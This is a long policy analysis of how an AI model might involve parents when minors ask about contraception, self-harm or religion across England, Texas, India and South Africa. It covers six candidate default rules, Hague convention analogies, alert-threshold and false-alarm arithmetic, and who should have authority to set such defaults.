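1. Local law: the assistant involves parents where the law of the user's location requires it, and otherwise leaves them out.
2. Strictest law: on each subject, the assistant applies everywhere the law that demands the most parental control.
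3. Worldwide standard: the assistant follows the principle of evolving capacities in every country, so it involves parents less as users grow older and more as the danger increases.
4. Parents' choice: a parent picks the degree of parental involvement, and the assistant does not answer until one has.
5. Minor's account: the assistant believes what the minor says about the family's norms, and involves parents as far as those norms require.
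6. Common minimum: the assistant meets a few requirements everywhere and adapts the rest to local law, services and custom.

To test the common minimum, suppose it requires the assistant to answer truthfully, to bring in a human when a life is at risk, and never to help deceive parents or turn a minor against them.

Most of these rules have supporters. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child in effect defends a worldwide standard in its general comments. OpenAI comes close to one in practice, since its principles do not vary by country and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that it released its teenage version globally. The sponsors of the CHATBOT Act want parents to choose. Childline relies partly on the minor's account when it lets a child who reports abuse at home decide what happens next. Nobody seems to defend the strictest law on principle, but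 companies move towards it when one restrictive rule is cheaper to run than several. Local law and the common minimum both have a precedent in the 1996 Hague child protection convention, a treaty that determines which country's law governs a child's care.

### The results

Binding law comes before all six defaults, because a default only fills gaps. The table therefore assumes that the user has any parental consent that local data law requires for an account.

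| Rule | Place | Contraception, age 15 | Self-harm, age 14 | Religion, age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local law | All four | Answers; leaves parents out | Helps; alerts nobody | Answers; leaves parents out |
| Strictest law | All four | Answers only if a parent approved the account | The same, and alerts the parents | Refuses, if bans on leaving a religion count |
| Worldwide standard | All four | Answers; encourages telling a parent | Helps; involves a suitable adult if the danger is serious | Answers; suggests ways to talk at home |
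| Parents' choice | All four | Waits, then does what the parent chose | The same | The same |
| Minor's account | All four | Answers; leaves parents out | Keeps the secret | Unclear |
| Common minimum | England | Answers; names the confidential NHS service | Helps; turns to the NHS or Childline if life is at risk | Answers; asks what would happen at home |
| Common minimum | Texas | Answers; explains the consent rule and offers help with asking a parent | Helps; turns to the 988 hotline; warns that a counsellor may tell parents | The same |
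| Common minimum | India | Answers; warns about police reports before naming a clinic | Helps; turns to the 1098 helpline | The same |
| Common minimum | South Africa | Answers; explains that a clinic can help in confidence | Helps; turns to a local crisis service | The same |

The local-law results are the same in all four places, although their medical laws differ so much. Those laws mostly regulate what a clinic does. The Texas rule settles who must consent before a clinic prescribes birth control, and it doesn't restrict who may explain how the pill works. If the assistant copied the clinic's rule, a 15-year-old in Amarillo would need a parent's permission to learn that shops sell emergency contraception over the counter. In India, an assistant that copied clinic staff would report its own users to the police. (Indian law might require this of the company anyway, whichever default it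 chose.)

A truthful answer must still reflect treatment law, because the teenager needs to know what will happen at the clinic. That law applies more directly when a clinic deploys the assistant itself. Counselling laws, such as Tennessee's, are also closer to covering a chat than prescription laws are.

The defaults differ most on self-harm. None of the four places seems to have a law like California's, which requires a chatbot's operator to alert the parents, so an assistant that did only what local law required would tell nobody. Under the strictest law, California's duty would apply everywhere, including in homes where the parents are causing the distress. The worldwide standard and the common minimum both allow the assistant to turn to someone other than the parents.

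In the religion case, the minor's account doesn't make clear what the assistant should do. The family presumably expects its children to keep the faith, and the teenager mentions that expectation to question it. The assistant would side with the parents against the user if it followed the family's norm, but it would no longer be following a family norm if it followed the user's wishes instead.

The strictest-law rule could spread religious restrictions. Some countries punish people for leaving Islam, and a developer that applied those laws worldwide would have to refuse to help a 16-year-old in Leeds who has doubts about Methodism. The rule is also ambiguous, because "strict" could mean more control for parents or more privacy for minors. The developer would have to choose one meaning first, since no company could apply worldwide both China's limits on reading minors' messages and the full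 record that the CHATBOT Act, as introduced, would give parents.

### Which place counts

Under the local law and common minimum defaults, the assistant has to know where the user is. Even if it gets the location right, that may not be the place whose rules should apply.

Clinic rules, parents' legal powers and family customs can each depend on a different place. A 15-year-old from Mumbai on a two-week holiday in London needs to know English clinic rules if she wants contraception this week, or Indian reporting duties if she plans to wait until she gets home. For a girl of the same age whose family has moved permanently from Chennai to Leeds, English law applies to the clinic, but her parents' expectations may still be those of Chennai, and the uncle she would trust with the secret may be from there too.

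Any guess about the country is risky, because an answer based on the wrong country's rules could lead to an unexpected police report or keep the teenager away from a confidential clinic. The assistant should ask which country or state she would visit a clinic in. She has little reason to lie, because a false answer gets her useless advice. If she would rather not say, the assistant can give the rules for the most likely places and say which place each rule applies to.

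Some users hide their location with software, and they may have good reasons, particularly if they are reading about religion in a country that punishes people for leaving their faith. An assistant should treat a hidden location as missing information, not as a sign of trouble.

The strictest law and the worldwide standard avoid part of this problem because they involve parents to the same degree everywhere. But the assistant still needs to know the user's location to describe the nearest clinic correctly.

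### What the Hague convention settles

Courts face a similar problem when a family has ties to more than one country. The 1996 *Convention on Jurisdiction, Applicable Law, Recognition, Enforcement and Co-operation* (Irish Treaty Series, 2012) covers children until they turn 18. It sets out which country's authorities may act to protect a child and which law governs parents' powers. Both usually depend on the child's habitual residence, the place where the child's life is centred. The family law firm iFLG points out that the treaty doesn't define the term, so courts decide it from the facts.

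Under Article 17, the law of the child's habitual residence governs how parents exercise their responsibility, so the governing law changes when the child settles in a new country. The *Practical Handbook on the Operation of the 1996 Hague Child Protection Convention*, published by HCCH, the organisation that oversees the treaty, gives non-urgent surgery as an example. In some countries, a parent who wants to arrange it needs the agreement of everyone else with parental responsibility. A family that settles in such a country must follow that rule, even if its old country had none. Anyone who already had parental responsibility keeps it after the move. For example, an unmarried father who acquired it at his child's birth keeps it even in a country where he would have needed a court order to get it.

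Under Article 20, these rules apply even when they lead to the law of a country outside the treaty. An English court deciding what powers the Mumbai girl's parents hold during the London holiday would therefore start from Indian law. Once the family had settled in Leeds, the court would use English law to decide how the parents may exercise those powers.

Three other provisions offer an assistant some guidance by analogy:

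- In urgent cases, Article 11 lets authorities act wherever the child happens to be, until the authorities with ordinary jurisdiction take over. An assistant should likewise direct a suicidal teenager to help nearby, whatever country the family comes from.
- If nobody can establish where a child habitually lives, Article 6 gives the task to the country where the child is.
- Article 22 lets a court refuse to apply a foreign law that is "manifestly contrary to public policy, taking into account the best interests of the child". This has the same structure as the common minimum, because local law applies unless the result falls below a basic standard.

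The treaty can't do much more than that here, because England is the only one of the four places in the table that applies it. Momoh (2025), in *A Practical Guide to the 1996 Hague Child Protection Convention*, counts 57 contracting states. HCCH's list of designated authorities, *Convention of 19 October 1996 on Jurisdiction, Applicable Law, Recognition, Enforcement*, includes the United Kingdom but not the United States, India or South Africa.

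The convention also addresses courts and public authorities, not companies, and an ordinary chat is not a measure to protect a child. It excludes "public measures of a general nature in matters of education or health", so it may not cover a statute on who can get contraceptives. It determines which country's law applies, but not how much a parent may know. A developer could use it to work out whether a stepmother can approve an account, but not whether she may read the conversations.

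Even on the question of approval, Article 19 gives a distant company little protection. It protects someone who deals in good faith with an adult who turns out not to be the child's legal representative, but only if both are in the same country. A Californian company that accepts consent from a stepmother in Lagos would not be protected.

### When telling parents does more good than harm

Every rule that allows an alert needs some way to decide when to send one. Suppose that telling parents brings a benefit B if the home is safe and does harm H if it is not, and let p be the chance that the home is unsafe. The expected value of telling them is

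(1 − p)B − pH,

which is positive only when p is below B/(B + H). If the harm in an unsafe home is nine times the benefit in a safe one, the limit is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If they are equal, it is 50%.

The limit falls if telling parents has other drawbacks. Some teenagers will stop confiding in the assistant once they know about alerts, and an alert to parents may replace help from a school nurse or an aunt. If these losses total C per alert, the limit becomes (B − C)/(B + H). If H is still nine times B and C is half of B, the developer should tell parents only when the risk is below 5%.

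These numbers are illustrative. No study seems to have measured B, H or p for alerts from an AI assistant. The clinic survey by Jones, Purcell and colleagues provides some indirect evidence about p. Girls whose parents didn't know about their visits were much less willing to keep coming if the clinic had to notify parents. Minors who ask for secrecy thus differ from minors in general, and presumably more of them live in unsafe homes.

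It is worth asking a teenager about home before sending an alert, because the answer can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of users' homes are unsafe. The assistant asks what would happen if the teenager's parents found out. Violence or being thrown out is the answer from 60% of teenagers in unsafe homes and 2% of those in safe ones, perhaps because the latter are exaggerating. Among teenagers who describe such a danger, 61% have unsafe homes, compared with about 2% of those who don't. With a limit of 10%, the assistant should avoid alerting the parents of the first group and could alert the parents of the second.

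B differs greatly across the three cases. In the contraception case it is probably small, because Widman and colleagues found only a weak link between talking to parents about sex and safer behaviour. If H were 99 times B, the limit would be 1%, so telling the parents would rarely be justified. In the self-harm case B may include the child's life, which could make it at least as large as H and put the limit at 50% or more. In the religion case it isn't clear what belongs in B. The parents gain a chance to answer their child's doubts, but the teenager may regard that as a harm.

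People who believe that parents have a right to know will object to the whole calculation, since people don't normally lose a right just because respecting it is expected to do more harm than good. The objection has some force when the parents have done nothing wrong. But even people who believe in the right would struggle to defend it if it required a company to inform a parent it had good reason to think was violent.

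### How many alerts would be false

The calculation so far assumes the assistant knows the teenager is in danger. In fact, software has to pick out a few conversations from an enormous number, and it will make more mistakes than most people expect.

In an illustrative population of 10 million teenagers, 0.1%, or 10,000, are in danger. A detector flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

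| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,950 | 58,950 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 9,940,050 | 9,941,050 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only one safe teenager in 200, but there are so many safe teenagers that only about 15% of the alerts are right. If 5% of the wrongly flagged teenagers have unsafe homes, the alerts would also expose about 2,500 teenagers to parents who might hurt them.

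The threshold for telling parents has to account for false alerts. Let q be the share of alerts that are right, and suppose a false alert has no effect in a safe home but does the full harm in an unsafe one. The limit on p becomes qB/(qB + H). When the harm (H) is nine times the benefit (B) and 15% of alerts are right, the limit drops from 10% to about 1.6%. If the harm and benefit are equal, as they might be when a life is at stake, it is still about 13%. Accurate detection therefore matters most for less serious dangers, where the harm of a false alert can easily outweigh the good of a correct one.

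Human reviewers can make the alerts more accurate. If they dismissed 90% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones, 63% of the remaining alerts would be right. But at ten minutes a case, they would need 9,825 hours to read 58,950 conversations. If that many arrived each week, the company would need about 250 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a small team of specially trained people, and accepts some false alarms because the company would rather alert a parent than stay silent.

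### What is known about the real numbers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the closest published figure for the share of users in danger. It estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That figure covers users of all ages, and not everyone who writes about suicide is about to attempt it. If 0.15% of teenage users were in danger, 21% of the illustrative detector's flags would be correct, instead of 15%. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it does not publish how many.

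Research on hospital records is less encouraging. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. The algorithms caught 45% to 82% of cases and correctly cleared 91% to 95% of other people. At the best of those values, a system that watched the same 10 million teenagers would send more than 500,000 alerts, and fewer than 2% would be right. Spittal and colleagues concluded that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening. However, the algorithms predicted what patients would do over months or years, mostly from medical records, and a teenager who types out a plan for tonight has given much stronger evidence.

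Parental alerts usually concern the next few hours, and suicide attempts are even harder to predict over such a short period because few people attempt suicide on any particular day. In a model of patients who have just left psychiatric hospital, *Suicide risk assessment* estimates about 77 false predictions of suicide for each correct one over a year, and 4,600 or more over a single day.

A teenager who is flagged by mistake may still need help. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* (Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski, 2023) uses a long-term study of Norwegian adolescents to argue that some of the people a model wrongly flags are at higher risk later, and calls these cases "true alarms". That is a good reason to offer a flagged teenager support, but a weaker reason to alert the parents, because only the alert would reveal anything to them. A developer could therefore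 show a helpline number on slight evidence and require much stronger evidence before contacting a family.

Companies that sell school monitoring software don't publish their false alarm rates, but an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025) gives figures for one school district. The software Gaggle sent the district in Lawrence, Kansas more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. A little over a third were real concerns, which is better than the illustrative 15%. But Gaggle also looks for things such as nudity, so these figures don't show how well software detects suicidal teenagers.

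ChatGPT may have the opposite problem. In tests for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the total in its headline, but this isn't a detection rate because not every prompt would have justified an alert. OpenAI disputed the results. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, quotes a spokesperson as saying that linking can take hours to activate, so most of the tests may have finished before alerts were working. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that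 none received a timely alert.

If the system does wait for a history, its alerts may be more accurate. Spittal and colleagues calculated how one hypothetical algorithm would perform in different groups. Only 0.1% of its warnings would be right for suicide in the general population, compared with 66% for repeat self-harm among patients already treated in hospital for self-harm. Someone with weeks of troubling conversations probably belongs to a higher-risk group than someone with one. But a 14-year-old who reveals a plan in a first conversation can't wait weeks for an alert.

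### Each rule at its best and worst

Local law has the advantage that the company didn't invent it. Parents and minors can look it up, and in a democracy they can campaign to change it. But it doesn't cover most of these questions, including self-harm, so an assistant that followed it could keep a dangerous secret simply because no legislature had considered chatbots. A bad law can also do more harm than no law. If a country required companies to identify teenagers who read about leaving its official religion, the assistant would report the 16-year-old to the government.

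A developer that doesn't know where its users live can apply the strictest law everywhere, and it will seldom break a consent rule by accident. That helps a small company with one lawyer. But under this default, a 15-year-old in Leeds whose father hits her must ask him to approve her account because Indian law requires a parent's approval.

A worldwide standard treats a teenager the same before and after the family emigrates. It also fits research by Icenogle and colleagues, who found that reasoning matured at similar ages in eleven countries. But the Convention sets no timetable, so someone at the company has to write one. The standard could also do serious damage if the company wrote it with only safe homes in mind. Advice to tell a parent is sound for most teenagers in the contraception case, but it could be disastrous for a girl whose brothers would beat her for having a boyfriend.

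Parents' choice is the only rule that lets families on the same street set different limits. It also matches what many parents want. In the interviews for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), one parent wanted to be told about any suicidal message, and parents asked for alerts with enough context and some guidance on how to respond. Such guidance might make telling them more helpful. The experts in the same study worried that constant oversight would discourage young people from opening up. The rule fails completely when a parent is abusive, because that parent can choose full access to the conversation. It also fails children whose parents never choose.

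The best reason to rely on the minor's account is that the minor usually knows more about the home than anyone at the company does. This default works well for a teenager who says an older sister handles these things in their family. But severe depression can distort a 14-year-old's view of how the parents would react. A teenager who wrongly believes that nobody at home would care may die because the assistant treated that belief as fact.

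The common minimum avoids several of these failures. It covers self-harm where the law doesn't, doesn't depend on the parents being kind, and still lets the assistant suggest a grandmother in one place and a school nurse in another. Its weakness is that someone must decide what goes into it, and a company could include its own opinions and call them universal. It is also the hardest default to maintain, because staff have to track clinic rules, reporting duties and helplines in every country, and 50 sets of state laws in the United States. An out-of-date entry could send a teenager to a clinic that is no longer allowed to keep the visit confidential.

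### Conclusions that hold under several rules

In the contraception case, local law, the worldwide standard, the minor's account and the common minimum all let the assistant give the 15-year-old the information without waiting for a parent. They differ in how strongly the assistant should encourage a conversation at home. The assistant would also answer if a parent had chosen an open setting. The results are the same in the religion case, except that it is unclear whose norms the minor's account describes.

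In the self-harm case, the worldwide standard, the strictest law and the common minimum all bring in another person when a life is at risk, and most parents would probably choose this too. The experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* were cautious about alerts, but mainly in situations short of a crisis. The defaults differ mainly on who that person should be. The strictest law names the parents, while the worldwide standard and the common minimum allow someone else if the home seems unsafe. The threshold calculation supports that flexibility, because one answer about home can move the risk across the limit.

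Only one of the six rules, parents' choice, gives parents full access to conversations, and only if they ask for it. Following the strictest law would also require full access if Congress passed the CHATBOT Act with the full-record provision still in it. Under every rule, the assistant also has to describe local clinics correctly, because teenagers need accurate directions whether or not they have a parent's permission.

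Agreement among the rules is weaker support than it looks. The worldwide standard and the common minimum are hardly independent, since they draw on many of the same ideas about children's rights. A father who thinks nobody should discuss contraception with his daughter before he has would reject both, and learning that local law leads to the same answer would only persuade him that the law has a gap.

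## Who should set the defaults

Suppose a father thinks nobody should discuss contraception with his daughter before he has. Even if he loses the argument about what the default should be, he can fairly ask who gave a software company the right to set it. At least six groups have some claim to set the default: legislatures, developers, deployers, parents, young people and international bodies.

### National legislatures

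In a democracy, a legislature has the clearest claim to set the defaults, because voters choose its members and can replace them. It can question doctors, police officers and parents before it acts, but it learns slowly about products that change every few months. Its members want to be re-elected, so a death after a chatbot conversation will probably influence them more than the many unreported cases in which teenagers got good advice. Most minors can't vote, though a few countries, including Austria and Brazil, let people vote at 16.

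UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* points out that few jurisdictions have adopted measures specific to chatbots, so developers can't leave every default to lawmakers. If a country has no rule on whether an assistant may tell a mother about her son's religious doubts, both telling her and staying silent are allowed, and the developer still has to choose one.

Some governments also use their power over families against minorities and critics. In Xinjiang, in western China, rules from 2016 bar parents from drawing their children into religious activities, which affects Uyghur Muslims most. In Russia, a 12-year-old drew an anti-war picture at school in 2022. The authorities later put her in a children's home, prosecuted her father for criticising the army online and asked a court to restrict his parental rights. A developer that always deferred to national law on family matters would have to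 side with these governments even against a parent and child who agree with each other.

But a private company has less standing to set these defaults than even a flawed legislature. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that when people disagree about rights, a vote in which everyone counts equally shows them more respect than a decision by a few judges. If judges have a weak claim to overrule a legislature, a product team in San Francisco has almost none, because nobody elected it and most of the people its rules affect live abroad.

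Waldron's argument gives a company good reason to obey democratic laws it dislikes, such as a parental consent rule that its staff think too strict. The argument is much weaker where people can't vote freely. It is also about who may impose a rule on others, but in the worst cases the company is only deciding whether to take part. A company doesn't need a mandate from voters to refuse to report what a 16-year-old reads, just as a locksmith doesn't need one to refuse to open a neighbour's door for the secret police.

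The comparison with a locksmith understates the company's reach, because a locksmith serves a few streets and a default can reach hundreds of millions of people who never chose it. So although a company can refuse to do serious harm on its own authority, it needs a better authority for anything it imposes on families, such as alerts that they can't turn off.

### How one country's rules reach others

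The law professor Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels effect" for how European Union rules spread when companies find it cheaper to run one product everywhere. Rules about children spread the same way. Many social networks set a minimum age of 13 around the world because of COPPA, the American children's privacy law, although only the U.S. Congress had voted for that age. In 2021, shortly before Britain began to enforce its code on designing online services for children, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s and TikTok announced that it would stop sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. Both changes reached users far outside Britain.

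Governments also borrow rules from each other, and companies encourage this. Australia's privacy regulator wants its draft children's code to match the British one, and Microsoft (2026) supported that aim in its response to the draft. A company that sells in both countries has less work if the rules agree.

A teenager in Accra may benefit from a British safeguard that Ghana's parliament never considered, but a mistake in American law can affect her in the same way. If Congress passed the CHATBOT Act with the full-record provision still in it, companies would have to build tools that let parents read and analyse everything a minor had typed. Companies could then offer those tools in other countries at little extra cost, and a government that wanted to know what its young people were reading could demand access to them. Developers can reduce this risk by switching on such features only where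 a law requires them.

### Developers and deployers

A developer's claim to set the defaults rests mainly on necessity, because it can't avoid choosing some. It also built the product, may have to answer for harm the product causes, and knows better than anyone how the model behaves, including how often an alert would be wrong. But it also wants to keep its users, avoid lawsuits and stay on good terms with governments. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" as one of three goals behind its rules for model behaviour.

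Any OpenAI employee can comment on the rules or propose a change. Dozens have contributed text, and a group from departments such as research, safety, policy and legal approves the final version. Outsiders can send feedback but have no vote. OpenAI also argues that even a very intelligent model couldn't work out the right rules by itself, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. That is a good argument for having people decide, but it doesn't show that those people should be OpenAI's employees.

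Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), has a similar origin. It lists company staff and several Claude models among its contributors, and thanks external reviewers. Anthropic has also begun talks with philosophers, clergy, lawyers, writers, psychologists and civic leaders, which it hopes might inform later versions. Some of these people are no doubt parents, but Anthropic isn't consulting them for that reason, and the groups it names don't include teenagers.

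Schools and clinics have a stronger claim to set the defaults for the smaller number of young people they serve. The law gives them duties of care, and parents have usually enrolled the child or brought them in. A school counsellor may also know that a pupil's father drinks, or which aunt collects her on Fridays. But schools fear blame, and may prefer to pass every alert to parents so that nobody can accuse them of hiding something.

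A school can just as easily leave parents out. UNICEF's *The evolving digital landscape and best interests of the child* quotes a parent who asked why a school hadn't explained the apps on its portal. The school had no answer, and the parent lost some trust in it.

### Parents, young people and international bodies

Parents know their own child and live with the consequences of a bad default, but they often know much less about the product. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) reports surveys in ten countries, including Brazil, Jordan, Pakistan and Serbia. On average, 38% of internet-using children aged 12 to 17 had used AI, compared with 12% of their parents or caregivers. The surveys ended in early 2025, so both figures are probably higher now. A mother who has never used a chatbot would still struggle to judge whether she needs a weekly summary,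 an emergency alert or a transcript.

A parent's conflict of interest is most serious when the child wants to talk about that parent. Parents have authority in their own homes, but nobody has elected any parent or parents' organisation to speak for other families.

Article 12 of the Convention gives young people a right to be heard. The Digital Futures Commission's *Children and Young People's Voices* takes this to mean that institutions whose decisions shape children's lives should make an effort to consult them. A 15-year-old knows better than any company whether an alert would bring help or a beating. But wanting fewer limits can bias a teenager's judgement, and young people can be badly wrong about the product. In *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025), a child in Sierra Leone aged 10 to 13 says that users can tell ChatGPT confidential information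 and "it won't tell anyone at all".

International bodies base their claim to set the defaults on treaties that governments have accepted. They can compare many countries, and they have started to apply the Convention to AI, for instance in the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published with several co-signatories. However, they depend on governments for money and access, and they sometimes work with the companies they advise. UNICEF tested its guidance on AI with government and business partners, according to its *Guidance on AI and children* (2025). Partners can show whether advice is practical, but they also have reason to prefer advice that is easy to follow. Families that reject the Convention also cannot vote out a UN committee.

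### Asking the public

Developers have tried to strengthen their claim by asking people outside their companies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The principles drawn from their votes overlapped by about half with those Anthropic had written. The company trained an experimental model on the public's principles, and in 2024 it adopted for Claude one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. Minors did not take part. Some participants must have been parents, but the project did not recruit them as parents.

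OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Researchers then had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

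Some of the agreement that figure measures may come from the ranking model's training and not from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules.

Disagreements centred on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it lists legitimacy among the study's limitations.

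The study gives almost no guidance on parents. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, lists the twelve principles that the prompts covered, such as fairness, objectivity and empathy, and none is about parents. OpenAI added its Under-18 Principles four months after publishing the original study, so the participants could not have judged them. The company does not report recruiting minors or parents as a group.

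The method would also need to change before it could settle a question like this one. OpenAI notes that participants judged each behaviour in isolation. They could approve of erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. Setting a default on telling parents inherently involves a trade-off, so participants would need to weigh the competing concerns together.

*CoVal* records the reasons behind people's rankings, which show how much disagreement a single default can hide. When one prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. *CoVal* publishes everyone's criteria, along with a shorter list of up to four compatible ones for each prompt. It warns that the shorter list often reflects the dominant views among participants, and in the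 Senegal example that list omitted the Islamic context.

On average, about 17 people supplied or rated the criteria for each prompt. If participants from each country were spread evenly across prompts, five or six of those people lived in the United States and about eleven in the other 18 countries combined. That may be enough people to discover a disagreement about family life, but it is far too few to determine what families in Kenya or India want.

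In a second round, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries ranked fresh answers. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the recorded criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *CoVal* is the most careful attempt so far to record why people disagree, but OpenAI released it as a research tool, not as a set of changes to its rules, so it has not yet changed a default.

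### What children asked for

Consultations with children have covered privacy from parents more directly, though mostly in relation to social media and games. UNICEF's *Children's Best Interests in Digital Policy and Practice* (2026) draws on 17 sessions with 209 children, grouped by age (10 to 13 and 14 to 17), in Brazil, India, Malaysia, Sierra Leone, Spain, Uganda and the United States. UNICEF does not treat the groups as representative of their countries.

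Younger children were more likely to accept supervision as protection. Many older children also accepted some supervision but objected to how it worked. They minded it less in games than on social media, which they saw as private. A teenager in Madrid complained that parental control apps treat a day on Instagram the same as a day reading a book.

In Atlanta, a participant aged 14 to 17 suggested that supervision should need "consent from both people". The group quickly noticed that a parent could threaten to take the phone away if the child said no. OpenAI's linked accounts, which a teenager has to accept, have the same weakness. A younger child in the same city asked, "What about orphans?" Any default that a parent must set up leaves out children with no parent able or willing to do so.

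Several participants proposed something between secrecy and full access. One teenager in Georgia suggested that parents could see how much time a child spends on an app, but not what the child likes or says there. Another, in California, wanted parents to approve purchases. Many wanted controls to loosen as they grew up.

An earlier consultation, for the UN committee's general comment on digital technology, found the same mixture of views. 5Rights Foundation's *Our Rights in a Digital World* (2021) summarises 69 workshops with people aged 9 to 22. The participants wanted parents to stop reading their messages and to let them keep their passwords secret, but many also wanted parents to guide them. In Croatia, an 11-year-old boy did not want his parents to spy on him online, while a 12-year-old boy thought parents should check his messages from time to time, so no national default could suit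 both.

The 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI* (2026) asked 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries who should be responsible for making AI safe and good for children. They could choose more than one answer, and 50% chose the companies that build it, 41% parents and families, 37% governments, and only 22% children themselves. These answers count against leaving safety to parental settings, but they don't show whether the children would want a company to contact their parents.

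Companies now consult young people too. Jackson and Benn (2026) write in *Safe Participation Framework* that members of Microsoft's AI Youth Futures Council want privacy, safety and participation to go together. Few people would disagree, but this doesn't help when the three conflict. A company that runs its own council also decides which of the council's views to publish. An independent body could ask harder questions, such as whether a 14-year-old would accept an alert about self-harm, and publish the answers even if the company disliked them.

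### A division of labour

None of the six groups has a good enough claim to decide everything, but different groups can decide different things. One way to divide the choices is by how much the right answer depends on local institutions or on a particular household.

| Level | Choices | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Truthful answers; honesty about who may see a chat; human help when a life is at risk; no help in deceiving parents or turning a child against them | Developers, after public consultation that includes minors and parents, and under outside review |
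| Country | Ages of consent; clinics' duties; mandatory reports; which service to call in an emergency | Legislatures and regulators, with advice from local professionals |
| Family | Time limits; study hours; optional features; suitable subjects for younger children; which relative to turn to | Parents at first, with the minor's say growing over time |

Schools and clinics come between the country and the family in setting defaults. They can narrow what an assistant does, for example by limiting it to homework, and can name the nurse or teacher to contact. They should not be able to make it lie to pupils about who reads their messages.

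The hardest decision is which level a question belongs to. The father in Amarillo would put contraception at the family level, and a developer that puts truthful answers at the top level has overruled him before he can change any settings. A reasonable arrangement would let parents restrict subjects for young children, show the child which restrictions apply, and relax them as the child gets older. This would still disappoint him, and the developer should admit that its rule is not neutral between him and his daughter.

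OpenAI already separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override, from defaults, which they can. But its system for ranking instructions covers only those from OpenAI, those businesses and users, and a parent is none of these when a teenager is typing. Parents instead influence the assistant through product settings, so their influence depends on which settings OpenAI chooses to build.

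Family settings also depend on each person having their own account. In Ghana, teenagers often share devices with their families and may share accounts as well, according to Microsoft's *Uplifting and empowering young people for an AI future* (2025). A parent with access to a shared account can see everyone's conversations, and a setting meant for a 9-year-old may also apply to a 17-year-old sister. This is another reason the protections in the top row should work without a parent's involvement, as UNICEF recommends for safety features in general.

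### Appeals and revision

Several people might want to challenge a decision: a teenager whose parents received a false alert, a mother who received no alert, an adult the system mistook for a minor, or a family that objects to the rule itself. The adult has the easiest remedy, since OpenAI lets users prove their age. People can also send the company comments on its rules, but unlike appeals, comments don't require a response.

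UNICEF wants governments to set minimum standards for handling children's complaints, including how quickly companies must respond. It also asks companies to take into account children's fear of repercussions. A minor who objects to an assistant informing her parents should therefore be able to complain without their permission or knowledge. A teenager would probably not complain about an alert sent to her father if he had to sign the complaint.

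An appeal can't undo an alert once a parent has seen it, so the minor needs a chance to object before the company sends it. Unless the danger is immediate, the assistant could explain that someone needs to know, ask whether telling a parent would be unsafe, and let the teenager suggest another adult. A trained person should then decide. British doctors follow a similar sequence before breaking confidence.

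A reviewer who handles one family's case can't rewrite a worldwide default, so objections to a general rule need a different forum. 5Rights Foundation's *New report clarifies best interests in digital tech regulation* calls for independent bodies with the power to stop companies from misusing the idea of a child's best interests. Existing regulators or children's commissioners could fill this role. They would have power only in their own country, but if several published the reasons for their decisions, a developer could compare them before changing the rule elsewhere.

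People must also be able to find the rule they want to challenge. OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for human readers. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, explains that Anthropic's constitution runs to 84 pages and addresses Claude first. Neither document is a convenient place for a parent in Chennai to learn when a company would contact her. A page in her language, with the date of the last change, would help her more.

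OpenAI revises its rules in response to public feedback, problems found in testing, policy changes and new products. A default about parents should also change when a country changes its law, or when follow-up with families shows that alerts do more harm than expected. Since children's views differ and their use of AI changes quickly, developers would have to consult them repeatedly. UNICEF's *How can the digital world uphold children's best interests?* recommends permanent arrangements for consulting children.

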